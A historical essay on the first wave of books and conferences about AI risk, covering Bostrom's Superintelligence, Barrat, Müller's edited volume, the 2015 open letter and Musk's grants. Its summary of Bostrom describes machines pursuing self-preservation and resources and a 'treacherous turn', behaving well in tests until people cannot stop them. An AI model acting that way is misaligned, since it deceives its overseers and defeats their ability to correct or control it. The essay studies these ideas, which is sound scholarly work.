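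Müller's other claim, that AGI-Impacts was "the first conference on risks of AI", is harder to defend. One bibliographic record places Omohundro's 2008 paper in a workshop on the "sociocultural, ethical and futurological implications" of AI, held with the Memphis conference. In 2009, the AAAI panel discussed loss of control, among other topics, and Eden's call for papers included the hazards of accelerating technology. AGI-Impacts may have been the first academic conference with "risks" in its title and an open call for papers, but researchers had been discussing these risks at other meetings for nearly five years.

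### From "singularity" to "risks"

The Oxford organisers had asked broad questions about the impact of intelligent machines and how to predict it, as well as about safety. Müller found that the submissions focused more on "risks" than on "impacts", so he dropped "impacts" from the title of the special issue. The word "general" was in the journal issue's title but not the book's, which made the book's title simpler and much broader in scope than most of its chapters.

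The decline of the word "singularity" was more striking. Only one of the 39 submissions had it in the title or subtitle, and no paper in the special issue used it to describe the future of AI. The papers referred instead to an "intelligence explosion", "superintelligence" or "AGI". In the book, only Bishop used "singularity", and he did so to criticise the idea. Müller thought the word had come to suggest transhumanism and a techno-optimism that equated intelligence with computing power. The newer terms were also more precise, since "singularity" covered three ideas that Yudkowsky had separated in 2007.

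Müller's evidence that academics had discredited the term "singularity" is suggestive but one-sided. People who submit papers to a conference on AGI are likely to write about AGI, and those who preferred "singularity" had recently been able to write for Eden's conference tracks and book. Some first-wave authors also kept the word for general readers, as Shanahan did in 2015. It may have put off referees more than book buyers, which would fit the Singularity Institute's choice of a blander name the month after the Oxford meeting.

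### "Normal ethics" and "existential risks"

Müller wrote two versions of his editorial, one in 2014 and one for the 2015 book. Both include his doubt about whether rigorous work was possible yet. In 2014 he defended the papers by saying that cautious progress was "better than nothing", and in the book he wrote that it was "better than rushing headlong into the dark". The 2015 version also adds a passage on a divide he saw emerging. People concerned with "normal ethics" stressed known problems such as military robots and doubted that AI would go very far, while those concerned with "existential risks" stressed what it might do to humanity if it did.

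Müller took Bishop and Dewey as examples of the two sides. He thought each side was ignoring something, and wrote that they needed to talk. Bostrom had dealt with consciousness and the meaning of mental states in a footnote, although philosophers of AI had argued about them for decades. Critics liked to repeat Hubert Dreyfus's joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Müller agreed that the history of AI was full of such mistakes, but he also agreed with Bostrom that past overconfidence does not prove AI impossible.

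People who worried about superintelligence usually described it as an agent with goals. Müller doubted whether anything could have goals, as opposed to a formal utility function, without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If nothing can, then a superintelligence with goals would be able to suffer, and people would have to treat it ethically. This raises a good question about what people might owe to machines, but it doesn't settle whether to worry about superintelligence, because a machine that merely maximises a utility function could be just as dangerous.

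The divide was less tidy than his labels suggest. Bishop wrote about present-day weapons and called them an existential threat. Thomas Dietterich, the AAAI's president, and Horvitz, a former president, had both served on the 2009 panel. In 2015 they wrote that "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact", but in the same statement they urged colleagues to help study the risks. The label "normal ethics" also covers two opinions that someone could hold separately, that superintelligence is impossible and that other problems are more urgent. Still, the separation Müller noticed lasted, and later researchers tried to measure it.

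### The time from meeting to book

| Meeting | Publication | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| First AGI conference, March 2008 | Proceedings, 2008 | Almost none |
| AAAI panel at Asilomar, February 2009 | Reprint in *Singularity Hypotheses*, April 2013 | Four years |
| Munich track, October 2010 | *Singularity Hypotheses*, April 2013 | Two and a half years |
| AGI-Impacts, December 2012 | *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, December 2015 | Three years |

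Editors mostly waited for essays, reviews and replies, and in Müller's case for a publisher to notice the journal's download figures. Printing took little time. The Memphis proceedings appeared the same year as the conference, and Bishop's chapter, which expands an essay from March 2015, was in print by December.

The delays make the publication dates a poor guide to why people wrote. Contributors to *Singularity Hypotheses* had to send their full essays by September 2011, so the editors had planned the book, and presumably received much of it, before any of the events in AI of 2012. Eight of Müller's 11 chapters after the editorial began as submissions to a conference in December 2012, and a ninth began as a keynote there. All of these people took up the subject before *Superintelligence* made it popular in 2014. Only Dewey's and Bishop's chapters were new to the book, and Bishop was responding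 to a television interview that Hawking gave in December 2014.

The books of the first wave also appeared close together partly because these delays differed in length. Eden's volume began with a conference track in 2009, Bostrom started his book the same year, and Müller's project began with a conference in 2012, yet all three books came out between April 2013 and December 2015. Academic interest had therefore been growing, from a very low level, for at least four years before the first of them appeared.

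Later editors could draw on people who had already written books. Victor Callaghan edited *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey* (2017) with Miller, Yampolskiy and Armstrong, each of whom had written one of the first books on AI risk. Springer published it in the same series as *Singularity Hypotheses* and kept the word "singularity", which Müller had considered discredited. The following year Yampolskiy edited *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* for CRC Press, which had also published Müller's book. He included Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", a paper first presented in Memphis ten years earlier.

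## The books for general readers and their reception

Edited volumes by philosophers and AI researchers were unlikely to reach many people outside universities. Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, published in October 2013, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, had a better chance. Barrat interviewed people and Bostrom analysed the problem step by step, but they reached similar conclusions. Bostrom's book received most of the publicity in 2014 and 2015.

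### Barrat's interviews

Barrat had made documentaries for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of books by Kurzweil, Barrat and Bostrom, Berke (2016) traces Barrat's interest in AI to an interview with Kurzweil in 2000. Barrat's book describes his travels to meet AI researchers and analysts. He wanted to know who would build a superintelligence and what they would want from it. According to Berke, Barrat drew "sinister conclusions" from Google's secrecy and from the aims of DARPA, the US defence research agency, in funding AI.

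Interviews are a good way to find out whether people are trying to build AGI and have thought about safety, but not whether anyone could control a superintelligence, because no interviewee had ever seen one. Barrat also cited accidents, such as the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices sharply down and up again within an hour. The crash is fair evidence that people will build systems too fast for them to supervise. But the trading programs were not intelligent and did nothing to prevent people from intervening, so inferring a risk of human extinction from such accidents depends on the arguments that Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky had already made.

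Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risks, reviewed Barrat's *Our Final Invention* in Scientific American. He liked its portraits of the people involved, which he thought readers could find nowhere else, and welcomed it as a counterweight to Kurzweil, whose tone he considered "dangerously optimistic". His main complaint was that Barrat devoted only about half a chapter to what anyone could do. Baum did not share Barrat's conviction that trouble was coming, but he thought a major AI event was much more probable than a major asteroid impact, which already got some serious attention. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI.

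### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's publisher introduced *Superintelligence* with a comparison. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people might come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way, except that people "get to make the first move". The book's main argument has six steps:

1. People could reach superintelligence by several paths, and AI is the most likely one.
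2. Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, its ability may rise very fast.
3. If it does, one project may get so far ahead that it can impose its goals on the whole world. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage.
4. By the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so the machine may not care about anything people value.
5. By the instrumental convergence thesis, the machine is likely to protect itself and acquire resources, and people may be in the way or may need the same resources.
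6. The default outcome may therefore be an existential catastrophe, unless the designers have already solved the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what they want.

Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than many newspaper versions of it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) reconstructs his argument premise by premise. In this reconstruction, Bostrom concludes only that catastrophe is a "plausible *default* outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself only "a serious possibility".

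For the first step, Bostrom compared AI with brain emulation, genetic enhancement, brain–computer interfaces and large networks of people and machines. He thought AI had enormous advantages, because people can copy and edit a program and give it more memory. He also borrowed Yudkowsky's suggestion that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

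In the second step, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, which Bostrom called optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. Suppose developers contribute 9 units of effort a year, and the machine contributes an amount equal to its own ability, which starts at 1. At first the developers do nine-tenths of the work. When the machine's ability reaches 9, it contributes as much as they do, and after this "crossover" it contributes more. Ability grows faster and faster if recalcitrance stays the same, but it grows by the same amount each year if recalcitrance rises as quickly as total effort.

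The formula does not specify how recalcitrance will behave, which is the question Good had left open in 1965. Brundage reports two objections. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them, which casts doubt on the link between effort and progress. Hanson repeated his view that intelligence consists of many separate skills, with "no one place to improve it", so one project could not get far ahead of the rest of the world. Grace's evidence concerns funding for human researchers, which may be a poor guide to a machine that gets better at research as it improves. Hanson's objection is more serious, because without the third step no single machine could impose its goals. But the fourth and fifth steps would apply just as well to a world with many such machines.

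### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom had published the fourth and fifth steps two years before the book, in "The Superintelligent Will" (Bostrom, 2012), a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system with this skill could use it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as easily as to cure diseases. He allowed some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

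Many readers would object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and do it. Kornai had argued something similar at the Oxford conference in 2012. Bostrom could answer with Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but he did not want to depend on it. Instead, he used Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be excellent at planning and at getting what he wants. Similarly, a machine might not be "rational" in a moral philosopher's sense and still be very powerful.

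This is a good defence of the thesis, but the thesis is only that such machines are possible. It includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to build one. Bostrom partly filled this gap by observing that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to give a machine than human values. Philosophy could not settle whether the methods people actually use would produce a machine with human-like goals.

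Bostrom's fifth step lists five things that would be useful for a wide range of goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He credited Omohundro with the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, and nobody would call this a drive. Bostrom also gave exceptions that Omohundro's critics could use. A machine might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or drop part of a goal if storing it would take more resources than it was likely to be worth.

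### The control problem

Designers could try to limit what a superintelligence can do, or they could try to give it suitable goals. Bostrom looked for the weak point in each proposal. A machine confined to answering questions, for example, could still be dangerous because people would act on its answers. Testing a machine while it is weak might not help either, since a machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn", and it makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good goals.

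Brundage found these chapters the most useful in the book because they explain why simple solutions fail, though none of the better solutions was detailed enough to put into practice. He thought the chapters on society were much thinner. Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but said little about which technologies these were or how to influence their pace. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage agreed, but noted that calls to build values into technology were not new.

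### What was new in the book

| Step | Earlier source | What Bostrom added |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good in 1965, Chalmers in 2010 | A formula for its speed and the idea of a crossover |
| Decisive advantage | Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson in 2008 | An analysis of when a lead would be large enough |
| Orthogonality | Yudkowsky's work of the 2000s | A name, an exact statement and a defence |
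| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro in 2008 | A more careful definition, with exceptions |
| Control problem | Wiener in 1960, Good in 1970, Yudkowsky from 2001 | A comparison of the proposed methods and how each might fail |

A well-read member of LessWrong would have recognised most of this, and reviewers mainly valued how Bostrom had put it together. Brundage called the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work, and thought it had refuted what Bostrom called the "null hypothesis", that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. Berke credited Bostrom with giving both sides the vocabulary "to address the same questions". Goertzel had found much of this lacking in 2010.

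Brundage was fairly close to the subject, since he had given a paper at the Oxford conference. Berke, writing for a US Air Force journal, was less impressed by all three authors she reviewed. She noted that Bostrom relied on a survey of experts who expected human-level AI in 20 to 30 years, and that researchers in the 1970s had also expected it in 20 years. She thought the three should have looked at earlier fears that did not come true, such as nuclear catastrophe, which cooperation and technical safeguards had helped to avert. She also thought that ordinary products already showed how difficult control was, for example in deciding how Apple's assistant Siri should answer a suicidal user, so nobody needed a doomsday scenario to understand the problem.

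### The publicity of 2014

The first widely read warning of 2014 came before Bostrom's book, in a short article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It was published on the Huffington Post website on 19 April, according to Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. A version appeared in The Independent on 1 May. The article was prompted by the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superintelligent machine. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history".

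The four men relied on Good's argument from 1965. They imagined an alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades, and people replying that they would leave the lights on. They wrote that this was more or less how the world was treating AI. They named Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge centre, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, all non-profits, as the main places where people were doing serious research. They did not mention Bostrom's forthcoming book.

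The Future of Life Institute had not yet held its launch event. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists its founders as Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The launch was at MIT on 24 May 2014, where the actor Alan Alda chaired a discussion of biotechnology as well as AI, according to Tegmark (2014) in *FLI launch event @ MIT*.

*Superintelligence* went on sale in Britain on 3 July. On 3 August Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second post, he hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (both posts are quoted in Pasick, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, 2014). A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Thousands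 of people shared or favorited the first post, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. ABC News told its audience about the book in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), roughly a month before Americans could buy it.

Musk also recommended Barrat's book, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. In October he said AI was probably the biggest existential threat. The following January Bill Gates, who had supplied a quotation for the cover of *Superintelligence*, wrote that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned. Pueyo lists *Superintelligence* as a *New York Times* bestseller but gives no date or rank, so the listing does not show how much Musk's post helped the book.

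### Puerto Rico and the open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with money and help from Tallinn and the Cambridge centre. It invited no journalists, and participants agreed not to repeat what others said without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists among the organisers Russell, Shanahan, the three founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2009. Unlike that panel, the conference included people from MIRI and Bostrom's institute. Selman, Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn spoke in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky joined the discussion afterwards.

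The other sessions were about the economy, the law, and how and when people might create human-level AI. The open letter that followed on 11 January was similarly broad. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute wrote the first draft. The letter described recent progress and recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which it said meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The Cambridge centre CSER reproduced the text in its announcement, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The text does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

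More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by the first day. The total later passed 5,000, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The signatures show that many researchers thought safety was a legitimate research topic, but they are weak evidence that the signatories feared losing control of a superintelligence, since someone worried only about self-driving cars could also have signed. An accompanying document on research priorities went further, noting that researchers disagreed widely about whether machines would surpass people at most mental tasks, but that few would confidently call the chance negligible.

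The press tended to report the letter as a warning. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) began with the need "to prevent dangers to society" and named Hawking and Musk before the universities and companies. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists 13 outlets that covered the letter, including the BBC and CNBC. Fifteen months earlier, when Barrat's book appeared, Baum wrote that AGI was "essentially never in the news".

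### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, most of it technical, and CSER (2015) announced it the same day. The gift was roughly 20 times the Singularity Institute's annual spending in 2011.

The institute then asked for proposals and received nearly 300. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced 37 winners on 1 July, who would share about $7 million over up to three years. About $6 million came from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, which feared that good proposals would otherwise get nothing. The average grant was therefore about $190,000, but the sizes varied a great deal:

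- Oxford and Cambridge got $1.5 million for a joint centre on AI policy, the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports.
- Heather Roff got $136,000 to study how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control".
- AI Impacts got $49,310, enough to keep a part-time researcher for a year, as Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, explained.

Several projects, including one led by Russell, were about machines that learn what people value instead of relying on a written list. MIRI received money to study how to align superintelligent systems with human interests. Other winners were mainstream AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, proposed to study how a learning system could recognise situations its designers had not foreseen and behave cautiously in them. This ability would be useful in an ordinary product and might also matter in a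 very capable machine.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) calls the programme the first set of grants that explicitly aimed to pay for mainstream academic work on AI safety. The organisers told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made the long application less worthwhile, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. The grants brought academics into the subject, but the winners included little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, and Open Philanthropy suspected that these problems were part of the reason.

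### Objections from AI researchers

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who had served on the 2009 panel, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem, if it ever came, was too far in the future for anyone to work on usefully. Brundage replied to such objections that Bostrom had accepted the long wait but thought the control problem hard enough to need research now. The comparison is also poor because several companies were trying to build AGI, whereas few people were trying to overpopulate Mars. Experts were also less sure than Ng that human-level AI was far off. In the survey that Pueyo cites, from 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040.

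A sounder version of Ng's objection is that research on a machine nobody can yet describe may turn out to be useless. Open Philanthropy called this the most significant risk of its grant. It is a reason to prefer projects like Dietterich's, which have some value either way.

Dietterich and Horvitz thought doomsday scenarios were closer to science fiction than to fact, but they did not oppose research. Both had signed the January letter, and Dietterich took one of the grants. A supporter of Bostrom could agree that a catastrophe was unlikely and still ask whether it was unlikely enough to ignore. Dietterich and Horvitz gave no probability, so it is hard to say how much they disagreed with him.

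Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading researchers in deep learning, questioned the intelligence explosion. In a magazine interview that Brundage quotes, he suggested that AI research might run into "a kind of wall", because problems become exponentially more complex, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. This could explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Computers might then become as clever as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but no cleverer. Bengio presented this as a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to offer more than informed guesses. That uncertainty weakens a confident prediction of doom more than it weakens Bostrom's conclusion, which required only that an explosion be a serious possibility.

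Other researchers dismissed *Superintelligence* as philosophy, with no data or experiments behind it. Bostrom had no superintelligence to observe, but neither did the researchers who were sure it would be harmless. Some of his claims are about what follows from given assumptions, and a critic can refute these only by finding a mistake in the reasoning. The criticism is stronger against his claims about what will probably happen, such as how fast a machine would improve or what goals its training would give it. These depend on facts about real systems, and in 2014 nobody had good evidence on them. Bostrom wrote tentatively on these points, which his defenders sometimes forgot.

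Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist, thought that Bostrom and his critics had both missed the political problem. In Pueyo's thought experiment, the technical problem is already solved and machines do what the companies that own them want. Companies that reinvest everything outgrow those that pay workers and shareholders, so competition gradually removes people from the economy, including the rich. The scenario's weakest point is its assumption that governments would do almost nothing, but it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that getting a machine to do what its owner wants would be enough.

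### Why Russell mattered

Russell's warnings about AI were harder to dismiss as uninformed than those of Bostrom, a philosopher, Hawking, a physicist, or Musk, an entrepreneur. He was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and had co-written the textbook from which many AI researchers had learned the subject. He had begun to speak about the danger on a panel at the 2013 IJCAI conference, before *Superintelligence* came out. He also had less to gain from the warning than an institute that depended on it for funds, although he later founded a research centre on the problem.

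His public position was fairly moderate. He told *Science* in 2015 that he knew of no large movement calling for regulation of AI, because people did not know how to write such rules. Nuclear regulations cover materials that inspectors can find, whereas AI regulations would have to cover "a bewildering variety of software that we cannot yet describe". He wanted his fellow researchers to change what they were trying to build.

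Russell was less influential among some younger deep learning researchers, who saw him as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that dominated before machine learning. They preferred to listen to Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who all played down the risk at the time. Russell's reputation, like Chalmers's, was not evidence for the argument, but it did make it harder to claim that no serious AI researcher was worried, and it probably made the January letter easier to sign.

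### What the books caused

Much of the publicity came before *Superintelligence* was published in July 2014, so the book cannot have caused it. This earlier publicity included Russell's first warnings, his article with Hawking and the launch of the Future of Life Institute. Moss (2014), in a notice from Cambridge's philosophy department on 6 May, describes Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as already advising the Cambridge centre. Tallinn backed that centre, Tegmark's institute and MIRI. The book and much of the publicity came from one small network of people, so some of what looks like the book's influence may have had the same causes as the book.

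The evidence of the book's influence is strongest for Musk's post, which named *Superintelligence* and recommended it. His gift is harder to explain. Kumar reports that Musk was moved to give by the widespread agreement among AI researchers in the letter, and quotes him saying "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The institute that published this account had organised the letter, so it had an interest in crediting it. Musk had also been worried for at least five months by then, and had just spent a weekend discussing the subject with Bostrom and Russell. The book may have helped to persuade him of the danger, and the letter may have helped to persuade him that there were researchers worth funding, but no one can say whether he would have given the money without the book.

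The Future of Humanity Institute claimed some credit for the letter, writing that it had been pushing for such research through Bostrom's book, its fellowships and its research programme. This modest claim is almost certainly true, since Dewey helped to draft the letter, but the institute did not separate the book's effect from that of its other work.

Nine months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, *Our Final Invention* gave much the same warning in easier prose and from a trade publisher, but it drew no similar response. A book for general readers was therefore not enough by itself. Bostrom's argument was more thorough and he had the prestige of Oxford, but he also published two months after Hawking's article, when newspapers were already covering the subject. Two books are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most.

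The publicity also came too late to explain why most of the first wave's authors started writing, since Bostrom and most of Müller's contributors were already at work by 2012. The people who signed the January letter gave "progress in AI research", not any of the books, as the reason the work was timely. They listed speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and self-driving vehicles.

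## Whether progress in AI explains the timing

Most of the results that the signatories of the January 2015 letter had in mind came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the program gives good answers. Researchers had struggled with deep learning for decades because their hardware was too slow. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, dates the improvement from 2010, when large collections of data and cheap video-game processors became widely available.

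The simplest explanation for the first books on AI risk is that their authors saw AI starting to work and became alarmed. This would also explain why nobody had written such books before. The first claim can be tested against when the books were written, and the second against earlier booms in AI.

### The milestones

In autumn 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for its nearest rival. By 2015 Google had a network with an error rate of 4.8 per cent on a common ImageNet test, slightly better than people's 5 per cent.

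In December 2013 DeepMind, a British company that wanted to build AGI, described a system that had learned to play seven Atari video games with no instruction except to improve its score. It did better than all previous programs at six of the games and better than people at three. In a boxing game, it learned to pin its opponent down and keep punching. Many AI researchers immediately saw why it mattered that one system could learn different games. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could not play even noughts and crosses.

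Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for half a billion dollars. DeepMind's conditions were that nobody would use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board would oversee the research as it came closer to AGI. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, but all eight of the first books were already out.

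### When the authors began

| Book | Earliest dated work | On sale | Milestones by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Singularity Rising* (Miller) | Essay on a related subject, due September 2011 | October 2012 | ImageNet, the same autumn |
| *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden and colleagues) | Conference track, 2009; call for essays, with abstracts due January 2011 | April 2013 | ImageNet |
| *Our Final Invention* (Barrat) | Interview with Kurzweil, 2000 | October 2013 | ImageNet |
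| *Smarter Than Us* (Armstrong) | Post in AI safety at Oxford, 2011 | 2014 | ImageNet, Atari |
| *Superintelligence* (Bostrom) | Begun 2009; draft, January 2011; announced by March 2012 | July 2014 | ImageNet, Atari, Google's purchase |
| *Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy) | Essay on a related subject, due September 2011 | June 2015 | ImageNet, Atari, Google's purchase |
| *The Technological Singularity* (Shanahan) | Reply to Chalmers, 2012 | August 2015 | ImageNet, Atari, Google's purchase |
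| *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller) | Conference papers, December 2012 | December 2015 | ImageNet, Atari, Google's purchase |

For Miller, Barrat, Armstrong, Yampolskiy and Shanahan, the second column gives a date by which the author was interested in the subject. He may have begun the book much later. The history of *Superintelligence* is much better documented.

In the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion, Bostrom was already writing about superintelligence, mainly for other transhumanists. Sandberg describes a 1997 paper in which Bostrom predicted that computers would have enough power for human-level AI between 2004 and 2024. He could predict this without seeing any impressive AI program, because computers were getting faster whether or not AI research was going well. In another early paper he argued that people would build superior machines if they had a guarantee of safety, and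 that without one "they will probably be created nevertheless".

*Superintelligence* grew out of the book on existential risks that Bostrom began in 2009. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom had also sketched chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, but found those problems less and less compelling. Ough dates the start of the work to the early 2010s, which would fit the progress explanation better but is probably a little late. People at the institute's Winter Intelligence Conference, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates to 14–17 January 2011, received an early manuscript. Bostrom therefore had a draft well over a year before the ImageNet result.

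The book then took three and a half years to come out. Muehlhauser cited it as forthcoming in March 2012 in his timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*. When a reader asked in the comments when it would be on sale, a reply, apparently from Muehlhauser, gave a 75 per cent chance that it would appear between 1 October 2013 and 1 April 2014. He later changed this to between March 2014 and June 2015. When asked about the delay, he attributed most of it to the publisher rather than to Bostrom's revisions. If *Superintelligence* had come out at the start of the first interval, it would have appeared on the same day as Barrat's book, before both the Atari paper and Google's purchase of DeepMind, so its good timing was partly luck.

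Progress in deep learning may have affected what Bostrom wrote, since he could have revised the text as new results appeared, but it can't have made him start. It can't have prompted *Singularity Hypotheses* either, or most of Müller's book, because those papers had been submitted and reviewed before December 2012. Miller's book went on sale too close to the ImageNet result to be a response to it. That leaves four books. Barrat had been interested in the subject for more than a decade, and Armstrong and Yampolskiy were working on AI safety by 2011. Progress is a more plausible explanation for the books of 2015, when Shanahan and the publishers could see that AI was improving and that *Superintelligence* had sold. Bishop's chapter in Müller's volume discusses networks that recognise cats, so recent results had at least given the critics something new to write about.

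DeepMind and the books also came partly from the same circle. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2011 conference where Bostrom's draft was going round, and another co-founder, Shane Legg, had debated safety with Yudkowsky in 2008. The company's successes were therefore not simply outside events that made writers take notice.

### Two earlier booms

AI had raised high hopes twice before. Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of the field, traced many old predictions to their original sources, and concluded that enthusiasm about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. John McCarthy reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Part of this confidence came from chess, because some researchers thought a program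 that played it brilliantly would have captured the core of human intelligence.

Muehlhauser also found that later writers had exaggerated the optimism. They often quote Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. Most early papers on AI did not mention how fast the field would progress, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines good at recognising patterns might need a quite different kind of computer, which would be very difficult to invent.

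Even so, many researchers expected human-level AI within their lifetimes, and none of them wrote a book mainly about its dangers. Khatchadourian quotes Simon as saying that people must keep the computer's goals "attuned with our own", and then adding, "I am not convinced that this will be difficult." If many of his colleagues agreed, that would explain their silence better than secret doubts about whether AI was coming.

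The second boom, in the 1980s, was about expert systems, programs that applied the rules used by human specialists to a narrow task. The computer company DEC used one to configure customers' orders, which by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks this excitement was mainly about useful products, although a few magazine articles made larger claims. The collection of forecasts he examined contained only three predictions of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

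The 1980s are a weak test of whether progress in AI produces books about its dangers, because companies that bought or sold software to check orders had no particular reason to think about superintelligence. The 1960s are a better test, and they count against the simple version of this explanation. High expectations of human-level AI lasted for about 17 years, which was enough time to write a book, since Bostrom took only five years to write his.

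### What the winters did

Funders cut their support for AI research when results disappointed them. In 1966 an official American committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text or would be able to soon, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple neural networks had serious limits, and funding for research on such networks then almost disappeared. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end its support for AI research in all but two universities. The American defence research agency DARPA also reduced its funding. Historians usually call such periods AI winters, but they disagree about the dates. Nils Nilsson, who was active in the field at the time, counted 1975 to 1985 as a boom.

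The winters made researchers careful about what they promised. Drew McDermott, who later replied to Chalmers, wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984 he chaired a discussion among senior researchers who feared that inflated expectations would end in disaster and wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public. They introduced the term "AI winter" as a warning while the AI business was still booming.

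Researchers who avoid talking about human-level AI for fear of seeming to exaggerate are unlikely to publish books about its possible dangers. Khatchadourian writes that the field broke its original goal into separate problems, such as vision and speech, and that questions about the consequences of success came to seem "distant, even silly". For at least one AI researcher, Oren Etzioni, the expectation that AI was far off was a reason to stop looking into the problem. He had written a short paper about it decades before 2015, then concluded that it was too remote to think about productively.

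This attitude was still common in 2009. Bart Selman, who helped run the AAAI panel at Asilomar, remembered the mood as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." But David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, thought it would be hubris to claim 99 per cent certainty that people were safe for 50 years.

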